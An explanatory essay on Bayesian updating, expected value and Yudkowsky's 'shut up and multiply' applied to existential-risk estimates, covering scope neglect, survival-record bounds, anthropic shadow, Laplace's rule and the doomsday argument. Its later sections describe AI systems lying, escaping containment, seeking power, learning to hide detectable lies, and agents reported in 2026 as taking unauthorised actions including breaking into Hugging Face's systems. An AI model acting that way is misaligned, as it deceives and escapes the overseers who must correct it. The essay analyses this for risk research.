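# Bayesian updating and "shut up and multiply" in estimates of existential risk

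## What "shut up and multiply" means and what it requires

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Researchers often state it as a percentage for a given period, such as the probability of extinction by 2100.

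The percentage is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It cannot be a frequency taken from past records, like an insurer's figure for the chance of a house fire, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. Two people with different information can hold different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake. The rules of probability constrain how one person's credences fit together and how they should change when new evidence arrives, a process called Bayesian updating. A decision requires a further calculation that includes the value of what is at stake, and "shut up and multiply" is a slogan for that calculation.

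### The slogan and its example

The slogan goes back to "Circular Altruism", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and reasoning. *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism*, a later post in a series revisiting his essays, dates it to 22 January 2008. The wording adapts "shut up and calculate", a physicists' retort to debates about what quantum mechanics means. In the later book version, *Feeling Moral*, hosted on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines that something is killing people and there are resources for only one of two plans. One plan saves 400 lives for certain, while the other has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving none.

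Most people, he writes, prefer the certain 400. He thinks this is foolish, because the gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives on average. He then describes the same plans as a choice between 100 certain deaths and a gamble with a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. He reports, without giving figures, that a majority then takes the gamble. The plans are the same, so at least one of the two reactions must come from the wording.

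Multiplying does not always favour the gamble. A chance of saving all 500 people beats saving 400 for certain only if it is above 80% (400/500). Yudkowsky imagines an enthusiast who hears the second description and protests that even a 75% chance of saving everyone would be worth taking, but that gamble would save only 375 people on average (0.75 × 500).

### Scope neglect

Yudkowsky's case for trusting the product over the feeling relies heavily on scope neglect, the tendency of people's concern to stay about the same as the number of lives or the amount of harm grows. The standard example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), in which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States so that migrating waterfowl wouldn't land in them. The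 three versions of the questionnaire differed only in whether the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The mean for 200,000 birds was 10% higher than the mean for 2,000, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three distributions of answers.

Exxon hired the research group behind the survey after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it seemed likely that public authorities would use surveys of this type to price the damage. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in a foreword to the 2010 reissue that the company put no pressure on them. The researchers kept 855 of the 1,205 responses to the bird questionnaire. The rest were mainly non-numeric replies, protest answers of $0 and outliers.

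Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, disputes the claim that responses to these surveys are generally insensitive to scope. He concedes that such results occur but blames survey design, saying respondents may doubt that a scheme will deliver what it promises, or may treat a poorly described good as a symbol of something larger. He also counts more than 30 tests on independent samples, contrary to the claim that few existed. The debate was still going when Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. The results of their baseline analysis were ambiguous.

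Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of value because it depends on what people can afford. Strict proportionality would have raised the mean in the bird survey from $80 to $8,000, which few respondents could have spent on waterfowl. The flat answers therefore do not prove that value rises in exact proportion to numbers. They do support the weaker claim that how strongly a person feels about a harm can be a poor guide to its size, and that is enough to motivate the slogan.

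### What the multiplication assumes about value

Comparing 450 with 400 makes sense only if the five-hundredth life counts for as much as the first, an assumption Yudkowsky states in a parenthesis. Money does not work that way for most people. crazy88's *Decision Theory FAQ* illustrates this with a choice between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. In dollars the gamble is better, since 0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million. But the first million may matter far more to the chooser than the next two. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. If $1 million has a utility of 1,000 and $3 million has a utility of 1,500, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1,500 = 750, so the certain million is the better choice.

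The value of saving lives also isn't always proportional to the number saved, most obviously when humanity could go extinct. Skeptic Ink's *Orbital Altruism* (2015) adapts Yudkowsky's gamble to this case. The chooser is the last person awake, with 5,000 people frozen in a colony ship above a habitable planet. After a malfunction, the chooser can either save 4,000 of them for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 5,000 and a 10% chance of losing everyone. Counting only passengers, the gamble has the higher expected value, 4,500 to 4,000. Now suppose that 4,000 people are enough to start again, and that humanity's continuation is worth as much as V further lives. The same method gives 4,000 + V for the safe option and 0.9 × (5,000 + V), or 4,500 + 0.9V, for the gamble, so the safe option is better whenever V is above 5,000.

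Six days after "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky set out his assumptions more fully in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (Read the Sequences), a reply to Paul Gowder, who had accused him of relying on intuitions he did not defend. Yudkowsky accepts that a 50% chance of a harm should weigh exactly half as much as the harm itself, and that two separate, independent harms are exactly twice as bad as one. He also accepts that for any two harms, however unequal, a small enough chance of the worse one is preferable to the certainty of the lesser one.

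He argues that anyone who wants more lives saved, and who chooses more than once, ends up adding and multiplying. Suppose a donor with $100 feels equally moved by saving 5,000 people and by saving 50,000. Five $20 gifts that each save 5,000 people save 25,000 in total, while one $100 gift to the larger effort saves 50,000. A donor who prefers the larger total cannot also treat the individual choices as equal.

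The usual objection is that some harms do not add up to others. Yudkowsky holds that hiccups for enough people would be worse than one person's fatal torture by sharks, and many readers disagree. He replies that if grave harms had absolute priority over slight ones, the slight ones would never affect any decision, because there is always some tiny chance of a grave harm. This is a good reply to absolute priority, but it does not address the view that the total badness of hiccups approaches a ceiling as more people have them. That view has the awkward consequence that how much it matters to spare one person a hiccup would depend on how many strangers already have hiccups. Estimates of existential risk mostly weigh deaths against deaths, so they do not have to settle how hiccups compare with torture, but they do need some rule for how value grows with the number of lives at stake.

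### When to trust the gut

LessWrong, the online forum most closely associated with Yudkowsky's essays, has a reference entry on the slogan that has become more cautious over time. An older version, *Shut up and multiply*, called it a key skill "to trust the math even when it feels wrong". The current version, *Shut Up and Multiply*, last updated in September 2021, restricts the advice to people who can tell that the intuition probably failed and the calculation did not. It advises anyone unsure which failed to "do the math, then go with your gut" until they have more experience.

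This is a serious restriction for estimates of existential risk. The probabilities are given in the example of the 500 lives, but in an estimate of extinction risk they come from somebody's judgement. Relevant experience is also hard to get, because there is no series of past extinctions on which to compare intuitions with calculations. If the answer seems absurd, the reason may be scope neglect, but it may also be that one of the inputs is wrong.

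### Two multiplications

In Yudkowsky's essay, the slogan means multiplying a probability by a value, such as 0.9 by 500 lives. In discussions of existential risk, "multiplying" now also means multiplying probabilities together, which is how many of the risk figures are produced. The two operations are easy to confuse because both appear in the same diagram. The *Decision Theory FAQ* draws a decision as a tree whose branches carry probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches to an end point gives the probability of reaching it, which is then multiplied by the end point's value. A person can accept one operation and distrust the other, and Yudkowsky has attacked many estimates that people reach by multiplying probabilities together.

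Multiplying probabilities correctly takes conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a large nuclear war this century, and a 5% chance of human extinction if such a war happens (both figures are invented). They should then put the chance of a large nuclear war that ends in extinction at 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

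The words "given A" can greatly change the result. Suppose a plant has a main pump and a backup, each with a 10% chance of failing in any one year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if the main pump usually fails because of floods that also ruin the backup, the chance that the backup fails given that the main pump has failed might be 80%. The chance of losing both is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

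Bayes' rule follows from the rule for conditional probability. Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E. The probability that both are true equals P(H) × P(E given H), and it also equals P(E) × P(H given E). Write the same equation for the case where H is false, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior is the credence held before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true multiplies those odds by three. The new odds are 3 to 9, or a credence of 25%.

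Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The blog Cold Takes gives the example of a scratch-off lottery ticket with an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000. The sum is $0 + $0.15 + $0.50 + $0.10, or about 75 cents, and ten of those cents come from the one-in-a-million prize. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a chapter on utilitarian reasoning, gives an example closer to the choices that existential risk presents. One charity would certainly save one patient. Another would give 1,000 people a drug that has a 1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The second charity saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives in expectation, but a donor who supports it has a 99% chance of saving no one.

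### From a starting credence to a decision

The full procedure chains these pieces together. The figures below are again invented, for an unspecified hazard.

1. Fix the event and the period. Here the event is that the hazard causes human extinction by 2100.
2. Choose a prior for the first thing that would have to happen. Say the credence that the hazard appears at all is 10%.
3. Update on evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the 10% becomes 25%.
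4. Multiply by the conditional probabilities of the remaining steps. If there is a 20% chance that containment fails once the hazard appears, and a 10% chance that everyone dies once containment has failed, the result is 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a per cent. This is a multi-step estimate. Some people skip the steps and give a direct estimate, a single probability for the final outcome.
5. Allow for uncertainty about the inputs and for the chance that the whole model is wrong, and combine the figure with other people's.
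6. Where there are forecasts by the same people or methods on questions that have since resolved, check how good they were.
7. Multiply by the stakes. If eight billion people are alive, a 0.5% chance of extinction amounts to 40 million deaths in expectation. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, to 0.45%, prevents 4 million of them in expectation, and a government or a donor can set its cost against that number.

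The last step counts only people alive at the time. If we also count the generations that extinction would prevent, the eight billion becomes a far larger number. When the stakes are large enough, even a tiny credence can dominate the decision, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

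## Where the starting probability comes from

The 10% prior in that worked example was invented. For ordinary risks, the prior usually comes from a base rate, which is how often an event happened in a set of past cases called the reference class. A car insurer might use the accident records of drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age. There are no past human extinctions to count, so people who estimate existential risk instead use how long humans have survived, how often smaller disasters happen, cases that seem similar and, in one argument, the number of people born so far.

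### The survival record

Humans have survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for a very long time, which limits how dangerous those hazards can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and take t to be 200,000 years, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*. If the extinction rate were about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be one in ten.

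They conclude that the true extinction rate is almost certainly below about 0.7% a century and probably below about 0.1%. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. These results are likelihoods, so someone who was nearly certain of a high extinction rate beforehand could still believe in one afterwards. But to still believe the rate is above 0.7% a century, they would need prior odds of around a million to one in favour of it.

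The fossil record fits these limits. Among the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, the highest median rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years.

The limits apply only to hazards that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI. As an example, the paper cites John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would still have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate consistent with humanity's record of survival.

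### Whether survivors can trust the record

If a past catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

In their main example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and people survive only 10% of eruptions. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Among periods with survivors, eruptions happen in 5 out of every 55, or about 9%. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

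Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but objects that it gives the frequency survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate, when they actually know the frequency and want the rate. Suppose the record covers 100 periods and shows nine eruptions, all survived. If the chance of surviving each eruption is 0.1, the chance of surviving all nine is 0.1⁹, whether eruptions are common or rare. It therefore cancels out of the likelihood ratio, and survivors can estimate the rate as they would estimate the bias of a coin from 100 flips. For any given rate, survivors' records do tend to contain unusually few eruptions, but survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

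A participant in the discussion of *Against anthropic shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single chamber loaded and the other with five, then pulls the trigger once and survives. The player should now put the odds at 5 to 1 that the gun was the safer one. This conclusion is sound even though a player who died could not have drawn any.

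Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits against this objection. They supposed that humans must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they can study their own past. If that step happens by chance, even at an extremely slow rate, the strictest limit moves only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, if extinction usually came quickly, the few populations that developed science would have done so quickly too, and would see a short history behind them.

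The record becomes uninformative only if the step takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks even this concession is unnecessary, because the correction takes for granted that humans reached science. Humans had to survive to reach science, so the fact that they did is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

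Thomas makes the stronger argument, though he admits that one step is bound to be controversial. He treats the chance of an eruption as an ordinary chance, without adjusting it for how many people would exist under each outcome. The limit on natural extinction needs no correction if he is right, and a small one if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

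Asteroid risk is the best case for reasoning from small events to large ones. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how often asteroids of a given energy arrive. They can then extend the model to impacts that nobody has seen, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

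Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, or about a 1 in 60,000 chance per century. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphites to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years.

The chance of extinction also depends on what people do. There is no comparable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Other natural hazards have messier records. One published estimate puts eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material 1.1 million years apart, while another puts them 17,000 years apart, a 65-fold difference. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and human communities in South Africa thrived before and after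 it.

titotal tries the same method on terrorism. A dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in the death toll divides the frequency by roughly the same factor. Extending the line until it reaches the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years.

titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The trend holds over three powers of ten, and the extrapolation needs another seven. A slight downward bend in the line could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The exponent that sets the slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and carrying a difference of 1.5 across seven powers of ten changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

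Estimating the risk of extinction from war takes less extrapolation. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, so extinction would need a war about 30 times as deadly relative to population. But nearly all the data come from wars without nuclear weapons. The same physics governs small and large asteroid impacts, whereas a war between nuclear powers could kill people in ways that past wars could not, such as by cooling the climate. We may therefore learn little about such a war from the trend in past wars.

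### Laplace's rule and the choice of a starting date

Another approach uses only the fact that something has not happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of days it has risen so far. According to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, critics including John Venn and John Maynard Keynes ridiculed the rule. Toby Ord, who helped derive the survival bound, nonetheless presented it at a seminar of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, as a way to set a prior for unprecedented events.

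The rule assumes that an event has the same unknown probability every year, and that every value of this probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n years without the event, the chance of getting through the next year without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of getting through the next m years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens at least once in those m years is therefore

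m/(n + m + 1).

For human extinction by 2100, m = 74, the number of years from 2027 to 2100. Someone worried about nuclear weapons might start counting in 1946, the first full year after their invention. Treating 2026 as complete, that makes n = 81, and the chance of extinction is 74/156, or 47%. Someone else might count all 300,000 years or so of human existence, which makes the chance 74/300,075, or 0.025%, about 1,900 times lower. Starting dates between these two give answers in between.

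| Start of the count | Years without extinction (n) | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.025% |
| Beginnings of farming | 12,000 | 0.6% |
| Industrial revolution (1760) | 267 | 22% |
| After the first nuclear weapons (1946) | 81 | 47% |

This is the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, the classes have different base rates, and the data do not show which one to use. The problem also affects ordinary forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, who use it to argue against basing policy on AI risk figures, quote an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Those classes contain cases in which the event happened, whereas every class in the table contains zero extinctions, so the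 answer depends entirely on how many uneventful years the estimator decides to count.

Sources disagree about whether to start counting in 1946. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, thinks counting from the advent of nuclear weapons is a fallacy, because human history will always have some recent landmark, and picking one after the fact gives a short record. Tom Davidson, who has written on AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the count should begin when the event becomes significantly more probable, because earlier years carry little information about the new danger.

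Davidson's criterion is the better one for nuclear war, which could not have happened before nuclear weapons. But it only justifies discarding the earlier evidence of safety, without supplying any evidence of danger. The 47% comes mostly from what the rule puts in place of the discarded record. With n = 0 and m = 1, the formula gives 1/2. A person applying it at the start of 1946 would have put the probability of extinction at 50% within the year and 99% within a century, though nobody had grounds for either figure.

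Davidson considers this the rule's main fault and proposes replacing the 50% with a more reasonable first-year probability. For nuclear war, he suggests looking at how often the two most powerful countries have begun an all-out war against each other. If the first-year probability is 1/M, his preferred formula is m/(n + m + M − 1), which is Laplace's rule when M is 2. With years counted from 1946, the formula gives a probability of extinction by 2100 of 29% if M is 100, 6.4% if M is 1,000 and 0.7% if M is 10,000. This removes the absurd starting point, but the result depends heavily on M.

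The choice of time unit causes a smaller problem, since Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of the event in the first year if the unit is a year, and in the first day if the unit is a day. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. For an event that has never happened, the corrected probability is m/(n + m), which changes the 47.4% in the nuclear example to 47.7%. Starting with a realistic first-year probability also removes most of the problem, because people would naturally choose a lower probability for a day than for a year.

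### Analogies for AI

Advanced AI has no track record, so people look for similar cases. One is the displacement of one species by another. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other hominin species to extinction, which suggests that a more capable newcomer can be fatal to its predecessors. Another is the industrial revolution, in which machines transformed work and society without causing human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor mention both, along with accidents that caused mass deaths, and object that none bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

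That complaint is fair when the analogies are used to produce numbers, but it is too strong if it means they are worthless, since the fate of other hominins shows that this kind of displacement is possible. The first analogy fits if advanced AI would act like a rival species with its own aims, and the second fits if it would remain a tool that its owners control. People who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about which of these is true, so choosing an analogy assumes much of the answer.

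The
question of when advanced AI will arrive is narrower and easier to fit to past cases. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since learned only that AGI has not yet appeared and how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI research.

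Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 more remaining. Davidson then replaces the rule's 50% first-year probability. He asks how often ambitious technologies succeed when a serious scientific field is trying to build them, and how often technologies transform work and society. Based on classes like these, he chooses a first-year probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A value of 1 in 300 lowers the chance by 2036 to 4%.

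Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. With his central assumptions, Davidson gets 8% when he counts growth in researcher-years and 15% when he counts growth in computing power. His final figure is about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. To get it, he combines the three ways of counting and reserves 10% of the initial weight for the possibility that AGI cannot be built, using weights he says he set by intuition.

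These priors are "semi-informative" because they use broad facts about technology but leave out how close AI systems seem to be to AGI. They also don't cover what happens after AGI arrives, so in a multi-step estimate of existential risk, Davidson's figure could serve as a prior only for the first step. It would then need updating on everything the person in isolation missed.

### The doomsday argument

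The doomsday argument takes all the humans who will ever live as its reference class. It assumes that nobody has any particular reason to think they were born unusually early or late among them. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives a simple version in which the total number of humans will be either 1 billion or 1 trillion, with equal prior probability. Someone then learns that they are among the first billion. This was certain if the total is 1 billion. If the total is 1 trillion, and the person reasons as if picked at random from everybody who ever lives, the probability was one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the even prior odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total.

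Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers in some suitable class. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) examines this assumption among several puzzling principles. Simpson uses similar reasoning to make a forecast. He takes the number of births so far, r, to be about 100 billion and assumes that births continue at 140 million a year. In his model, the chance that there will be no more than B further births is B/(B + r).

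Simpson wrote in 2016, with 84 years of the century left and so about 12 billion births to come. The formula gives 12/112, or 11%. He also lets the number of past births vary by a factor of three in either direction, which raises the figure slightly. His published result is a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the century, or about 0.2% a year.

The formula is almost the same as Laplace's, with births in place of years. Using births makes the estimate much higher because so many births are recent. About 10.4 billion births would occur from 2027 to 2100, giving a 9.4% chance of extinction, compared with 0.025% when the same human history is counted in years.

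The usual objection is that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, a principle called the Self-Indication Assumption. In the simple example, the larger total has a thousand times as many people, so the principle multiplies its odds by 1,000 and exactly cancels the argument. Simpson replies that a universe with more observers may have more civilisations rather than bigger ones, so the principle gives no reason to expect a long future for ours. This answers the objection, but it makes a forecast about humanity depend on assumptions about the sizes of civilisations elsewhere, about which there is no data.

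A more practical reason to give the argument little weight is that its formula uses only data on births. If every country gave up its nuclear weapons tomorrow and the birth rate stayed the same, the forecast would not change. A defender can say that the forecast is only a prior, to be updated on facts like these, but then the final estimate depends almost entirely on those facts.

### When reference classes disagree

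One reply to the reference class problem is to use several classes at once. Where the starting date is arbitrary, Davidson recommends averaging the answers from a few plausible dates. For extinction by 2100, the simple average of 47% and 0.025% is 24%, which is about half the larger number and would hardly change if the smaller one were zero. The average also gives too much weight to a rule that has already performed badly.

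Davidson mentions a better method, which is to reweight each rule by how well it predicted the record so far. Suppose that in 1946 someone gave equal weight to a Laplace count starting that year and a Laplace count covering all of human existence. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 81 years was 1 in 82 under the first count and more than 99.9% under the second. Since humanity did survive, the weight on the first count falls from 50% to 1.2%, and the combined chance of extinction by 2100 is then about 0.6%.

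The low figure depends on having included such a bad rule, so this does not solve the problem. If the 1946 count is replaced with one that has a first-year probability of 1 in 1,000, the combined figure is 3.1%. Under that version, humanity had a 92.5% chance of surviving the 81 years, so the version keeps 48% of the weight. Eighty-one years without extinction are strong evidence against a rule that gave early extinction a high probability, but weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Estimators mostly disagree within a range like that.

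The other reply is to treat the reference class as a starting point and update on more specific evidence, as Davidson does with his 8%. But a bad starting point can still distort the estimate after a good deal of evidence. Suppose one person starts at 47% and another at 0.025%, and both then see evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if extinction is coming by 2100 as if it is not. The first moves to 90% and the second to 0.25%. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds stays at roughly 3,500 to 1. To bring the second person to 50%, the evidence would have to be about 4,000 times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not.

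## How evidence is supposed to change the estimate, and how it does

Few single events are 4,000 times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, so most updates should be much smaller. The size of an update depends on how probable the event was under each hypothesis.

### One update, step by step

Take someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and then learns something new. They need to ask how probable this evidence was if the catastrophe is going to happen, and how probable it was if it isn't. Suppose the answers are 60% and 20%. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the catastrophe happens in 100, and the evidence appears in 60 of those. It also appears in 180 of the other 900. The evidence therefore appears in 240 cases, 60 of which end in catastrophe, so their credence should rise to 60/240, or 25%.

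The likelihood ratio here is 60/20 = 3, so the odds form also gives 25%. Other ratios move the same prior to different estimates.

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1/2 | 1 to 18 | about 5% |

Only the ratio between the two answers matters, so 6% and 2% would also have led to 25%. Even a shocking event leaves the estimate at 10% if it was equally probable either way.

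The likelihood ratios of successive pieces of evidence multiply. Three pieces with a ratio of 3 each turn odds of 1 to 9 into 27 to 9, or a probability of 75%. But each ratio must be conditional on the earlier evidence. If one software flaw caused three accidents, the second and third add little to the first, and the right answer is closer to 25%.

### Warning shots

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak AI system seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, and people notice and correct it. The system might lie to people, break out of a contained environment or gain unauthorised access to resources. Carlsmith treats a warning shot as important evidence that the methods used to build such systems do not reliably prevent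 unintended power-seeking.

Carlsmith also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects the opposite. If progress is gradual, Garfinkel says, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and will hopefully stop building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith agrees that failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries.

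But he thinks relying on this is too optimistic. Developers may fix the visible behaviour but not its cause, since a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would catch, so failures could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. And some developers may carry on anyway, for profit or because their competitors do. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896.

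The two expectations concern different parts of the estimate, as an invented example shows. Someone gives a 40% chance that advanced AI is hard to align. They put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if it is hard and zero if it is easy, which makes 10% overall. They put the chance of a warning shot at 60% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy.

When a warning shot comes, the likelihood ratio of 3 raises their credence that alignment is hard from 40% to 67%. If nobody reacts, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.67 × 25%, or about 17%. But suppose they already expected a warning shot to prompt reforms, leaving only a 10% chance of catastrophe if alignment is hard. The warning shot then lowers their estimate to about 7%. For the two cases to average to the initial 25%, they must also have put the chance of catastrophe at 47.5% if alignment is hard and no warning comes. A period without warning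 shots would therefore raise their estimate.

| Expected reaction to a warning shot | Estimate after a warning shot | Estimate if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Effective reforms | 6.7% | 11.9% |

The failure is bad news about the technology in both rows, but whether it makes a bad outcome more likely depends on how people respond.

### Why the prior must equal the expected posterior

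The overall chance of a warning shot in this example is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. Weighting the two estimates in either row by 36% and 64% gives 10%, which is the original estimate. This holds for any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E, because the expected posterior is

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

Someone who expects good evidence to make them more worried on average should therefore be more worried already.

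In an essay on AI risk, Carlsmith explains why this still allows someone to predict the direction of their next update, which people sometimes think it rules out. A person who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise. Their expected confidence after reading is still 99%, because the likely small rise to 100% balances the unlikely fall to zero.

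Worry can rise predictably too. In another of his examples, people are in a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign there and raise their estimate to 10%, but the missing sign would not justify raising it to 50%.

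Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake in his own report. He had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed (0.05/0.65), and he realised that actually encountering one would frighten him more than an 8% risk would warrant. By May 2022 his estimate of the risk by 2070 was above 10%.

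The algebra also limits how far any piece of evidence can raise a credence. P(H and E) cannot exceed P(H), so P(H given E) cannot exceed P(H)/P(E). Evidence that a person thought 50% likely can at most double their credence, and evidence they thought 90% likely can raise 10% to no more than about 11%. Carlsmith applies the same limit to a lifetime of evidence, so that someone whose credence is 1% should think they have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Likewise, people who are nearly certain of catastrophe should think it unlikely that they will ever become much less certain.

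Other people's opinions are also evidence. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions, reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 1%. Their written arguments did not change his mind much. But he reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, he should become at least somewhat less worried on seeing lower ones. The required change is small if the low numbers were expected. Suppose someone whose estimate is 10% thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecasters will give low numbers, and would move to 18% on seeing high ones. On seeing low numbers, they should then move to 8%, since 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%.

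The rule applies only to changes that a person expects to be reasonable. Carlsmith gives the exception of someone with a fear of flying, who should not raise their estimate of a crash in advance just because they know it will seem more probable once they are on the plane. He generally trusts his future self on AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

### What people concluded from the incidents of 2026

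In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that builds AI tools. Commentators on AI risk disagreed about what this implied.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the incident was entirely predictable and that he finds it hard to understand people who updated on it. His position is consistent if he did expect it, because someone who had given such an incident a 95% chance could raise a 10% estimate of existential risk to 10.5% at most.

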